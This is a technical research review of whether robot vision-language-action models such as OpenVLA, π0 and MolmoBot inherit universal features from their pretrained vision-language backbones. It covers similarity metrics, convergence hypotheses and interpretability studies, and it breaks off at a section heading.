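# Whether vision-language-action robot models inherit universal features from pretrained vision-language models

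## What does a robot model take from a vision-language model?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures. They copy its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and train them further on recordings of robots performing tasks. Developers built RT-2, OpenVLA and the π0 family this way.

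Separately trained networks sometimes develop the same internal features, which researchers call universality. Two VLAs might share a feature because any competent controller has to represent certain physical facts, such as the distance to an object. They might also have inherited the feature from vision-language models pretrained on web data, or learned it because they share robot recordings and an architecture. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing which weights a robot model copies and which it learns from scratch, and this varies by design.

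### Inside a VLM

*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a widely studied open robot model, describes most recent VLMs as having three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A small projector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, which processes patches and pieces of text as tokens in one sequence. The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to bring in information from other tokens and outputs an updated vector for each token. Researchers look for features in these intermediate vectors, called activations. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token.

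OpenVLA starts from Prismatic-7B, a VLM whose parts were each pretrained separately. Its two vision encoders are SigLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Its language model is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The combined network was then trained on only about one million image-and-text and text-only samples, a tiny amount compared with what its parts had already seen. "Web pretraining" therefore covers several training runs, and a feature that a robot model shares with its VLM may have formed before the VLM was assembled.

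### From picture to motor command

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced the term "vision-language-action model" and trained two existing VLMs to write robot actions as text. At each control step, the VLM receives a camera picture and a text prompt asking what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. It then writes eight integers, one after another. The first is a flag that can end the episode, the next three shift the gripper, three more rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. Software converts the integers into a movement, the arm carries it out, and the cycle repeats with a new picture.

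The integers are bin numbers. RT-2 divides the permitted range of every continuous quantity into 256 equal bins. If a sideways shift could range from −5 to +5 centimetres, each bin would cover about 0.4 millimetres, and bin 192 would mean a shift of roughly 2.5 centimetres to one side. PaLI-X, one of the two VLMs, already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, so the bins could use those. PaLM-E did not, so Brohan and colleagues reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bins. OpenVLA likewise reassigns the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary.

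In this design, the robot model is the old VLM with a few hundred repurposed symbols, so no weights start from random values. Training then adjusts the copied weights. Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 with the original web data mixed into every batch, which this report calls co-training, whereas OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations and scored only on its action tokens. OpenVLA's training made 27 passes through the dataset, while a language model's training usually makes one or two.

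Generating actions one token at a time is slow. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, runs at one to three steps per second, and OpenVLA runs at about six on a consumer graphics card.

### Adding an action expert

The company Physical Intelligence took a different approach in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). It copied the weights of PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, and added a randomly initialized action expert with 300 million parameters. The copied weights (the backbone) process the images and instruction, while the expert processes joint angles and actions. The attention step connects the two, so the action tokens can use what the backbone has computed about the scene.

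The expert generates movements by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into data. Take a recorded sequence of actions $A$ and a sequence of pure noise $\epsilon$, and mix them:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The straight path between them has velocity $A - \epsilon$. The expert learns to predict this velocity from the mixture and the observation $o$ (images, instruction, joint angles), with squared error as the loss. (The π0 paper prints the target with the opposite sign, which does not fit its own sampling rule.) To act, the system draws fresh noise and takes ten small steps along the predicted velocity $v$:

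$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

π0 produces actions in chunks of 50, which is one second of motion at its top control rate of 50 commands per second. The backbone processes the images only once per chunk, because the system stores the backbone's attention values and reruns only the expert.

Its successor, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), uses both methods in turn. The backbone first trains for 280,000 steps on actions written as compressed tokens, alongside captions, questions about images and other web tasks. A randomly initialised action expert then joins the backbone, which has already been trained to predict actions, and training continues for 80,000 more steps, again with web data in the mixture.

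SmolVLA is a small model that Hugging Face and its partners built for cheap hardware. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) interleave two kinds of layer in the action expert: cross-attention layers, where action tokens take in information from the VLM, and self-attention layers, where they take in information only from one another. Adding the self-attention layers gave smoother movements on real robots. The backbone comes from a VLM named SmolVLM-2, but SmolVLA keeps only the first half of its language model's layers, so the robot model doesn't receive any features from the upper half.

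Robot models differ in how much the weights they copy from a vision-language model can change during robot training. *OpenVLA* reports that retraining the vision encoder was crucial, and hypothesizes that the web-trained encoder lacked fine spatial detail. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which describes a policy named MolmoBot, instead reports freezing the SigLIP encoder, partly to keep the network from fitting the quirks of simulated images. Because MolmoBot's encoder is frozen, its features are certain to survive robot training, and the open question is what happens to those in the language-model layers above.

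### Who descends from whom

| Robot model | VLM whose weights it copies | Parts added for control |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | PaLI-X or PaLM-E | none |
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B (Llama 2, SigLIP, DINOv2) | none |
| π0, π0.5 | PaliGemma (Gemma, SigLIP) | action expert |
| SmolVLA | SmolVLM-2 (SmolLM2, SigLIP), half the layers | interleaved action expert |
| MolmoBot | Molmo2-4B (with a SigLIP encoder) | flow-matching action head |
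| MolmoAct2 | Molmo2-ER | action expert, after a token-only stage |
| GR00T N1.5 | Eagle | diffusion transformer |

Two entries rest on less direct evidence than the others. The π0.5 paper describes its starting weights only as a standard web-trained VLM. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) labels the π0.5 backbone in its experiments as PaliGemma, and is also the source for listing Eagle as the backbone of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5.

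The two most recent models in the table, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, are both from 2026 and start from *Molmo2* (2026), an open family of VLMs whose training includes video and pointing at objects. MolmoBot was then trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, with no data from real robots. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a training order like that of π0.5, in which the backbone first learns to predict robot actions as tokens and a flow-matching expert is added later.

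Similar features in different robot models are weaker evidence of universality when the models share pretrained components. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds similar internal structures in MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 and concludes that the structures are not specific to one model, but these three models derive from only two VLMs. Separate VLM families are not fully independent either, since Prismatic, PaliGemma, SmolVLM-2 and Molmo2-4B all use a SigLIP-type encoder, though not necessarily the same version.

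MolmoBot-Pi0, a model from the MolmoBot paper, seems especially useful here. It has the same architecture as π0 and starts from the same PaliGemma weights, with a newly initialized action expert, but it was trained only on the simulated demonstrations. Any internal features it shares with π0 therefore cannot come from shared robot recordings.

### Three stages, and which of them a study compares

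Training produces three versions of the network: the VLM, the generalist VLA after robot pretraining, and the VLA after task fine-tuning. For π0, robot pretraining used about 10,000 hours of Physical Intelligence's own demonstrations, from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, together with public datasets. Task fine-tuning used anywhere from five hours of data for a simple task to more than a hundred for a hard one. The π papers call these two stages "pre-training" and "post-training", while the OpenVLA paper refers to robot pretraining as "fine-tuning" a VLM.

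Studies of what a robot model keeps from its VLM compare different pairs of models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) makes two comparisons. The first is between PaliGemma and π0, which covers robot pretraining. The second is between π0-FAST, a version that writes actions as tokens, and a copy fine-tuned on one robot's data. In the second comparison, almost all the changes were in action tokens. This result is informative about task fine-tuning, but it can't show whether web knowledge was lost earlier. Comparing the original VLM with a fully fine-tuned robot model covers both stages but can't separate their effects. MolmoBot's main tabletop policy has no task fine-tuning stage.

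### Tools for looking inside

In this report, a feature is a direction or a low-dimensional shape in a model's activations that tracks some property of the input or the task. For example, if a model has a direction for "fast", its activations lie further along that direction when fast motion is relevant.

A linear probe tests whether a linear function, $Wa + b$, can recover a quantity from a model's activations. Here $a$ is the activation vector, and $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that a probe on the 20th layer of MolmoBot's backbone recovers the gripper's position with an $R^2$ of 0.92 (1 would be perfect) in simulated houses that were not in its training data. The backbone receives no joint angles, so the information must have come through the cameras. The paper adds that the policy may not use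 a quantity that a probe can recover.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to choose in advance which features to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hope each entry will represent something a person can recognise. Grant and colleagues allowed 64 active entries at a time, from dictionaries four or eight times as wide as the activations. They treat an entry as part of the mechanism only if intervening on the model during a run produces the same effect.

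Success rate, the usual measure of behaviour, is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. It is a coarse measure, and scoring varies between studies. The π0 experiments gave partial credit, such as the fraction of objects placed in the right bin, while simulated benchmarks normally count each trial as a success or a failure.

### LIBERO, SimplerEnv and DROID

LIBERO, one of two simulated benchmarks that recur in this literature, has 40 tasks in four suites. Three suites vary the layout, the objects or the goal, and the fourth, LIBERO-Long, contains ten tasks with several steps. Developers usually fine-tune a model on LIBERO's own demonstrations before testing it, so a LIBERO result measures the model after the third stage of training. Fine-tuned VLAs succeed more than 90 percent of the time, but Grant and colleagues point out that moving an object by a few centimetres can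 make them fail. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the instruction or the scene.

SimplerEnv simulates real laboratory set-ups, which makes it a cheap substitute for hardware tests. Grant and colleagues used ten of its tasks, with two types of robot.

DROID is a large collection of real demonstrations with a seven-jointed Franka arm in many different places. It also defines a standard setup for the arm and cameras, so that laboratories can run the same model on matching equipment. π0's training mixture includes DROID, and some versions of the π models are fine-tuned on it. OpenVLA's developers included it at a weight of 10 percent, but removed it for the final third of training because the model's accuracy on it stayed low. If a feature appears in several of these models on DROID images, it could therefore come partly from training on DROID.

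### Why anyone expected inheritance

The original argument for building robot models from VLMs was that robot data is scarce. In 2024 the largest robot manipulation datasets held between 100,000 and one million examples, while VLMs learn from billions of images and tokens. If a robot model could keep what the VLM had learned, it would not need a demonstration for every object and every phrase.

The first striking results came from RT-2, which Brohan and colleagues tested in about 6,000 trials. The robot could place objects next to particular numbers or icons that were absent from the robot data. When the model wrote out a reasoning step first, it could pick a rock as an improvised hammer, or an energy drink for someone tired. Robot demonstrations from an office kitchen do not teach this, so the web is the obvious source. Brohan and colleagues described the result as the transfer of web knowledge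 to control, and later developers adopted the idea. The π0 paper, for example, explicitly describes inheriting a VLM's general knowledge and semantic reasoning.

Brohan and colleagues also state that RT-2's physical skills stayed within the range of its robot data. Web data changed what the arm reached for but did not add new movements. This suggests that inherited features are more likely to involve recognizing objects and understanding words than representing distance, contact or joint angles. The trials do not show which internal features carried the knowledge. RT-2 also continued training on web data throughout its robot training, so even a feature it shares with its VLM may have survived because of that continued training, and a model trained without web data at this stage might have forgotten it.

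## How could one tell a borrowed feature from one the physical world forces?

Finding the same feature in two robot models doesn't show where it came from. The strength of this evidence depends on how much separately trained networks have in common anyway.

### Universality before robots

Researchers first studied universality in image classifiers, under the name convergent learning. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each unit (one number in a layer's activations) in one network, they found the most strongly correlated unit in another network over the same images. The correlations ranged from near 1 for the best pairs to near 0.3 for the worst, so some units had no real counterpart. Groups of units matched better than single units. Two networks often used different units to cover the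 same small subspace, which is a good reason not to treat a single unit as a feature.

How closely two networks' features match also depends on the layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) found that networks trained on different image datasets had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones. An edge detector that appears in two robot models is therefore weak evidence that they share a pretrained model, since almost any vision network develops one.

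Work on language models has compared the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of individual units. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each SAE entry from one with the most correlated entry from the other. They then tested whether the paired entries were arranged more similarly in the two models than random pairs were. Similarity was high in the middle layers. However, the main comparisons were all between models from the same family, such as two sizes of Pythia or two generations of Gemma, and the researchers dropped poor pairs before scoring, including those that responded mainly to punctuation.

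A comparison can also miss shared features because of the method used to find them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations of the same model and changed only the random seed. In one case, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, only 30 percent of the features appeared under both seeds. If an SAE comparison of two robot models finds 30 percent overlap, that might be the most overlap the method can detect.

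In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four small language models from different families, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model, which avoided the need for matching. The shared dictionary kept 96.6 percent of the variance that dedicated SAEs explained, and its entries correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. Some of this advantage comes from the training loss, which rewards entries that let one model's code reconstruct another model's activations. However, the advantage persisted when active entries were selected separately for each model. Ognev and colleagues claim only that these four models can share a dictionary, which seems proportionate to the evidence.

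### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models grow more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. If web-trained models all ended up with the same features, swapping one VLM for another would change little, and we would expect different backbones to share features.

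Their argument starts from an idealized world made of separate events. A certain kind of network learns to tell things that occur close together from things that don't. At its optimum, the dot product between its vectors for two observations $a$ and $b$ is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of seeing the two together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so an image network and a text network learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues add three reasons to expect convergence in practice. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions.

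"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that the weak point in its argument is the assumption that observations correspond one-to-one with states of the world. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, for example, and models with access to fundamentally different information can't reach identical representations. The paper also notes that robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because expensive, slow hardware limits the data.

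Some critics accept that the representations are similar but reject the conclusion that they converge on the same reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the probability distribution over events isn't a representation at all, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions whether observed convergence implies a single underlying reality, and suggests that a stronger hypothesis would need an active, task-based analysis. For robots too, a high similarity score between two policies doesn't establish that physics caused the similarity, so researchers have to vary the training to find out.

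### Two similarity scores and their chance levels

Both common scores begin by running the same $n$ inputs through two networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the resulting activations, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

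where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. Rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by one number, leaves it unchanged. This is useful because two networks can hold the same arrangement of inputs along different axes.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest inputs. Let $N_k^X(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in the first network, and $N_k^Y(i)$ those in the second. The score is the average fraction the two lists share:

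$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

With 1,000 inputs, each input has 999 possible neighbours. If two networks are unrelated, each of the 10 neighbours on the first network's list has a 10 in 999 chance of appearing on the second's, so the expected score is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues reached 0.16 between vision and language models, on a set of about this size. That is sixteen times chance, so the relationship is real, but the agreement is weak because more than eight of every ten neighbours differ. They left open whether to call this strong or weak alignment, and both descriptions are fair.

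The chance level of CKA is less obvious. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it grows with the width of the network relative to the number of inputs. For two sets of independent random activations, each of width $d$, the formula above gives roughly $d/(n+d)$, so with a width of 2,000 and 500 images, noise would score about 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this figure, but a raw CKA of 0.8 between two robot backbones still means little without a baseline. Reporting the best score over all pairs of layers inflates the result further, especially for deeper models, which have more pairs that could score high by chance.

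To correct the score, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, recompute the score many times, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds the shuffled scores. If a study reports the score for its best pair of layers, it must also use the best pair from each shuffled run.

Consecutive frames of a robot demonstration are nearly identical, so in almost any network each frame's nearest neighbours are the frames just before and after it. This alone makes the overlap between two networks' neighbours high. A fair test would remove near-duplicates and shuffle whole demonstrations instead of single frames.

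### What the 2026 tests found

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's capability, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, with a correlation of 0.86. After it, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic rise with scale. Neighbour overlap barely changed, at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

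Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute how local that surviving agreement is. In a set of 1,024 captioned pictures, ten neighbours make up 1 percent of the total, and the nearest picture to a car may be any vehicle because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbour count at ten and enlarged the set, so the test required finer distinctions. The overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Chance overlap falls too, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance (the paper prints 800, which fits a set of one million), but more than 99 percent of the neighbours differ.

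In the larger sets, pairs of image models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the score alone doesn't explain the drop. The overlap between images and text also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1 percent of the set as the set grew. Image and text models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words. Recent language models also did not continue the upward trend when the researchers measured capability with reasoning tests, although the trend partly held on two older measures of language modelling.

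In their analysis of CKA on ImageNet photographs, three directions carried 80 percent of the weight in the score. In a robot model, a feature that tracks whether the gripper is touching something might take up one small direction, so it could appear or vanish with hardly any effect on a layer's CKA. A claim about a particular feature therefore needs a test of that feature, with whole-layer scores as useful background.

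### Agreement up to a rotation

A November 2026 result looks more favourable to the Platonic hypothesis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares how activations affect output across models. For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then tested whether a single rotation could map one model's word directions onto another's.

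Across 23 language models from five families, the arrangement of these directions had a chance-corrected CKA of 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words gave a score of 0.002. Some of the 0.78 comes from the output vocabulary, though. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept only the trained output vectors, the score was still 0.57.

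They also tested the directions causally, by fitting the rotation on 6,000 words, using it to carry other words' directions into a second model, and adding those directions to that model's activations. Pushing a model towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely, and the side effects of the rotated directions correlated at 0.72 with those of the second model's own directions. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92 percent of the best linear map's correlation. When a VLM was given a photograph of one object, adding a rotated direction from a language model changed the object the VLM named in 87 percent of tests.

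That VLM had learned from paired images and text, so a stricter test used image classifiers that had never seen text. Rotated language-model directions still pushed these classifiers towards the right class, but with only 23 percent of the effect of the classifiers' own directions, and 20 percent in reverse. About two-thirds of the push also went to closely related classes. Most of what transferred was therefore the broad category, which fits Koepke and colleagues' finding.

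Two of the exceptions, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, are relatives of the encoders in robot models. DINOv2 showed no more alignment than a random baseline, and SigLIP 2's alignment disappeared once the researchers removed what its paired text encoder could explain. This kind of universality seems to depend on training a network to name things. Murphy and Brostow didn't test motor commands, which are what robot policies output.

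The features of VLM backbones are probably universal to a fair degree. VLMs all learn from both images and text, so two of them should resemble each other more than an image model resembles a language model, and Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models working in the same medium stay similar even in fine detail. But these experiments mostly used captioned photographs, ImageNet and single words, not robot camera images. Two robot models with different backbones may share a feature because both VLMs already had it, so using different backbones does not rule out inheritance.

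### Four explanations for a shared feature

The simplest explanation for a feature shared by two robot models is that both started from the same pretrained model. If two robot models start from PaliGemma and neither training run disturbs one of its features, both will have that feature, whether or not it helps the robot.

A second possibility is that physics forces any policy that succeeds at the task to track the quantity. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) gives a small example without pretraining. Its networks learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and those that balanced it well had more similar internal representations than those that balanced it poorly, even though their actions diverged. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the idea to networks that predict how an environment will change. It proposes that accurately predicting the same environment pushes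 these networks towards a shared structure, and reports supporting evidence as well as limits that depend on the architecture.

Policies trained on the same robot data can share features that the physical world doesn't force. If a dataset's operators always approach a cup from the right, every policy trained on it may develop a feature for that approach. This could happen in practice because the DROID dataset is widely used.

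The last explanation is a shared architecture or input format. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks with different architectures on three simple tasks, and on each task the similarity scores clustered by architecture. Robot models often share many design choices, from image patches to action chunks. Murphy and Brostow obtained a score of 0.57 with random layers, so a score can be that high before those layers have learned anything.

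The first two explanations are compatible, because a feature can be both inherited and forced. It is inherited if the robot model got it from the VLM, and forced if the robot model would have formed it anyway. Web photographs depict a physical world, where near objects hide far ones and unsupported objects fall. A VLM may learn a feature for occlusion because occlusion is part of how images are structured, and a robot model may then copy that feature.

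This holds only for constraints of the visible world. A robot's body adds others, such as how far its elbow bends, how wide its gripper opens and how quickly its motors respond. Web images contain almost no information about these limits for a particular arm, and the VLM never receives that arm's joint angles or commands, so a feature that tracks a joint limit has to come from robot training. Because "physical" covers both kinds of constraint, a result about one is easily mistaken for a result about the other.

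### What five comparisons would show

Each comparison below starts from a robot policy with a known feature and changes one part of its training history. The entries show what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the feature.

| Comparison | Common ancestor | Physical constraint | Common robot data | Common architecture or format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same backbone, different robot data | feature shared | shared | lost | shared |
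| Different backbones, same robot data | lost, unless both VLMs had it | shared | shared | shared if the format matches |
| Policy trained from scratch on the same data | absent | present if the policy succeeds | present | present |
| The VLM before robot training | present | visible world: usually present; body: absent | absent | may be present |
| Different robot body | kept | visible world: kept; body: changes | may change with the new data | kept if the format matches |

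The first row describes π0 and MolmoBot-Pi0. If they share a feature, common robot data is the only explanation ruled out. A feature found in only one of them is harder to interpret, because the other's dataset may contain no task that needs it.

When two policies are built on different VLMs, researchers should measure how similar those VLMs were before any robot training. If the policies have a similarity of 0.5 and their VLMs already had 0.45, the shared robot data contributed little to the similarity. The similar structures found in MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 need this baseline too.

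The most direct test of whether a feature depends on the pretrained vision-language model is to train a policy from scratch and check whether the feature still appears. The test works only if the new policy performs about as well as the original, because physical constraints force features only on policies that succeed at the task. A policy that drops every cup could lack a feature for grip even if holding a cup requires one.

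Checking the original VLM takes less compute because it requires no training. The check should run the VLM and the policy on the same robot images. The policy can't have copied a feature that the VLM lacks. If the VLM already has the feature, robot data wasn't needed to create it, though robot training may still have strengthened it or given it a new use.

Changing the robot's body separates the two kinds of physical constraint. If the new arm has a shorter reach, a feature for the reach limit should shift accordingly, while a feature for occlusion should stay the same. But a new arm also requires new demonstrations and looks different in the camera image. Researchers would need matched scenes for the two robots, and the same-backbone comparison to estimate how much new data alone changes a feature.

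Every row of the table lists nearly the same expected result whether a feature is forced by the visible world or comes from a shared architecture. Distinguishing these explanations requires another control, such as a network with the same architecture and random weights, or a successful policy with a different architecture.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose researchers find two SAE entries in policy A. One is active when the gripper is near the limit of its reach, and the other when one object hides another. In every other model, they look for the entry that correlates best with each of these over the same scenes, or over matched scenes where the robot differs. The numbers below are invented.

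| Model compared with policy A | Near reach limit | One object hides another |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A again, with a second SAE | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Policy A again, with shuffled images | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Same backbone, different robot data | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Different backbone, same robot data | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Trained from scratch, equally successful | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The VLM before robot training | 0.20 | 0.80 |
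| Different robot body | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The first two rows show the range of scores to expect. A perfect copy would score only about 0.90, because a second SAE doesn't recover the entry exactly. Unrelated features would still score about 0.15, because the best match among thousands of entries always has some correlation.

The reach feature scores barely above that floor in the VLM, so the policy didn't inherit it. Changing the robot data lowers the score only to 0.80, so the feature probably doesn't come from a quirk of one dataset. Changing the body lowers it to 0.30, which makes a constraint of the robot's body the best explanation. The feature could still be tracking the arm's appearance, which researchers could check by keeping the same arm and tightening its joint limits in software.

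The occlusion feature was in the VLM and survived robot training, so it counts as inherited. But the policy trained from scratch also developed it, with a score of 0.75, so robot training would have produced the feature without pretraining. Either the visible world or the architecture could be responsible. If an untrained network of the same design scored 0.20, the architecture alone would not be enough to produce the feature.

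That reading would reverse if the from-scratch policy had scored 0.20 and the policy with a different backbone 0.25, while the VLM stayed at 0.80. Only the shared pretrained weights would then explain the match. The occlusion feature would be borrowed in the strict sense that the robot has it because the weights were copied, and an equally successful robot that started without them lacks it.

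## What does robot training change inside the backbone?

Three studies have compared checkpoints, which are copies of a backbone saved at different points in training. Häon and colleagues compare PaliGemma with a robot model built from it, and π0-FAST with a copy fine-tuned on DROID. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) follows π0.5 and OpenVLA from the original VLM through both stages of robot training. Grant and colleagues compare OpenVLA with a later version of itself. Both versions had already learned to control robots, so the comparison gives only indirect evidence about what OpenVLA inherited from the VLM.

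### Reading a layer as lists of words

Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes every token's vector separately. Häon and colleagues studied the feed-forward step with a method that Geva and colleagues developed for language models in 2022. It starts from the fact that the step's output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, w_i$$

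Here $x$ is the incoming vector, and the $w_i$, called value vectors, are fixed once training ends. Only the weights $f_i(x)$ depend on the input. Each layer of PaliGemma has 16,384 value vectors, and for a given token the step might add twice one of them, half of another and almost nothing of the rest.

A value vector has the same length as the vector from which the model predicts its next token. Researchers can therefore multiply the value vector by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then list the highest-scoring ones. For one value vector in PaliGemma's 14th layer, the list includes "mouse", "keyboard", "keys" and the French "clavier". Adding that vector pushes the model towards predicting those words. In early layers, the list only approximates a vector's effect, because later layers also respond to what an early layer adds.

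Häon and colleagues preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder because it needs no extra data, and open robot datasets are unlikely to cover every concept a robot model might retain from its VLM.

Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers, in PaliGemma and in the robot model. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They classed the pattern as non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as words starting with the same three letters, and as semantic otherwise. Interpretable patterns and semantic patterns each appeared at similar rates in the two models. In the robot model, one vector in layer 15 favoured "strong" and "tough", and one in layer 18 favoured given names such as "javier", "jorge" and "alberto". They concluded that robot training had not destroyed the meaningful organization of these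 layers, even though the robot model outputs only actions.

The paper calls the robot model π0, but its token lists include action tokens, which the flow-matching π0 doesn't have, so it was probably π0-FAST. With either model, the comparison covers robot pretraining.

The result gives some support to inheritance, but the test is weak. It used 180 vectors per model out of about 295,000. If roughly half of the vectors are interpretable, chance variation could hide a real change of about ten percentage points. The criterion is also loose, since a vector counts as interpretable even when 26 of its top 30 tokens fit no pattern.

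A bigger problem is that Häon and colleagues compared rates, not individual vectors. If robot training had turned the keyboard vector into a vector for "strong", the robot model would have lost one semantic feature and gained another, but the rate would be unchanged. Training doesn't reorder the vectors, so researchers could compare each one with its earlier version, which would test inheritance much more directly. This check matters because Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks, so a vector aligned with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another.

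### Action tokens at every depth

Häon and colleagues looked for a boundary between early layers that work out the task and late layers that produce motor commands by counting action tokens among the top 100 tokens of each value vector. In both OpenVLA and π0, action tokens were most common in the final layer but made up at least a few percent of these top tokens in every layer. The researchers infer that the models refine their actions continuously from the earliest layers on.

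A few percent is more than an even share, which would be 0.8 percent, since OpenVLA has 256 action tokens in a vocabulary of about 32,000. However, OpenVLA reused the least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary, and these might have appeared on many lists before any robot training. The count also depends on the output matrix, which robot training changes too. If the output entries for action tokens grow, those tokens rank higher on the lists even if the value vectors haven't changed. Counting the same 256 tokens in the original VLM, and projecting its value vectors through the new output matrix, would show how much of the effect comes from the layers themselves.

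Häon and colleagues also claim that robot training rewired less than 25 percent of the feed-forward neurons for action prediction (each neuron corresponds to one value vector). Until someone derives this figure, it is best treated as an impression rather than a measurement. It appears only in the paper's introduction, and they don't define "rewired", set a threshold or count the neurons that meet it in the main text or the appendix. The nearest evidence is the share of action tokens in the vectors' top-100 lists, but that doesn't show how many neurons changed. A share of 20 percent could mean that every vector has 20 action tokens on its list, in which case robot training has touched every neuron. It could also mean that a fifth of the vectors have only action tokens and the rest have none, in which case training has left most neurons alone.

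Grant and colleagues instead assign value vectors to categories of robot-related words. The share of neurons they associate with motion verbs such as "pick" and "push" rises from 25.8 percent in the first layer of π0.5's backbone to 40.3 percent in the last. The share for the gripper's state rises from 6.1 to 18.2 percent, while the share for objects falls from 22.3 to 17.7 percent. They interpret this as a progression from what the model sees to what it should do.

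The analysis doesn't include PaliGemma before robot training for comparison, so the same progression may have already existed. The categories also seem too inclusive. Together, the five cover 97 percent of the neurons in the last layer, which leaves almost no room for other topics, such as keyboards or given names. A similar analysis of a model descended from OpenVLA links about two-thirds of the last layer's neurons to the spatial sense of "in" and 61 percent to "on". These are common English words, so an ordinary language model might give similar figures.

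*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* cautions that methods like this one assume a model has a single output matrix and a single stream of activations leading to it, as language models do. When a robot model breaks these assumptions, as many do, the methods still produce plausible numbers, but the numbers no longer mean the same thing. In π0, for example, actions come from a separate expert that gets information from the backbone through attention. A word list for the backbone describes the text the backbone would produce, which may differ from what it passes to the expert.

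### What task fine-tuning moves

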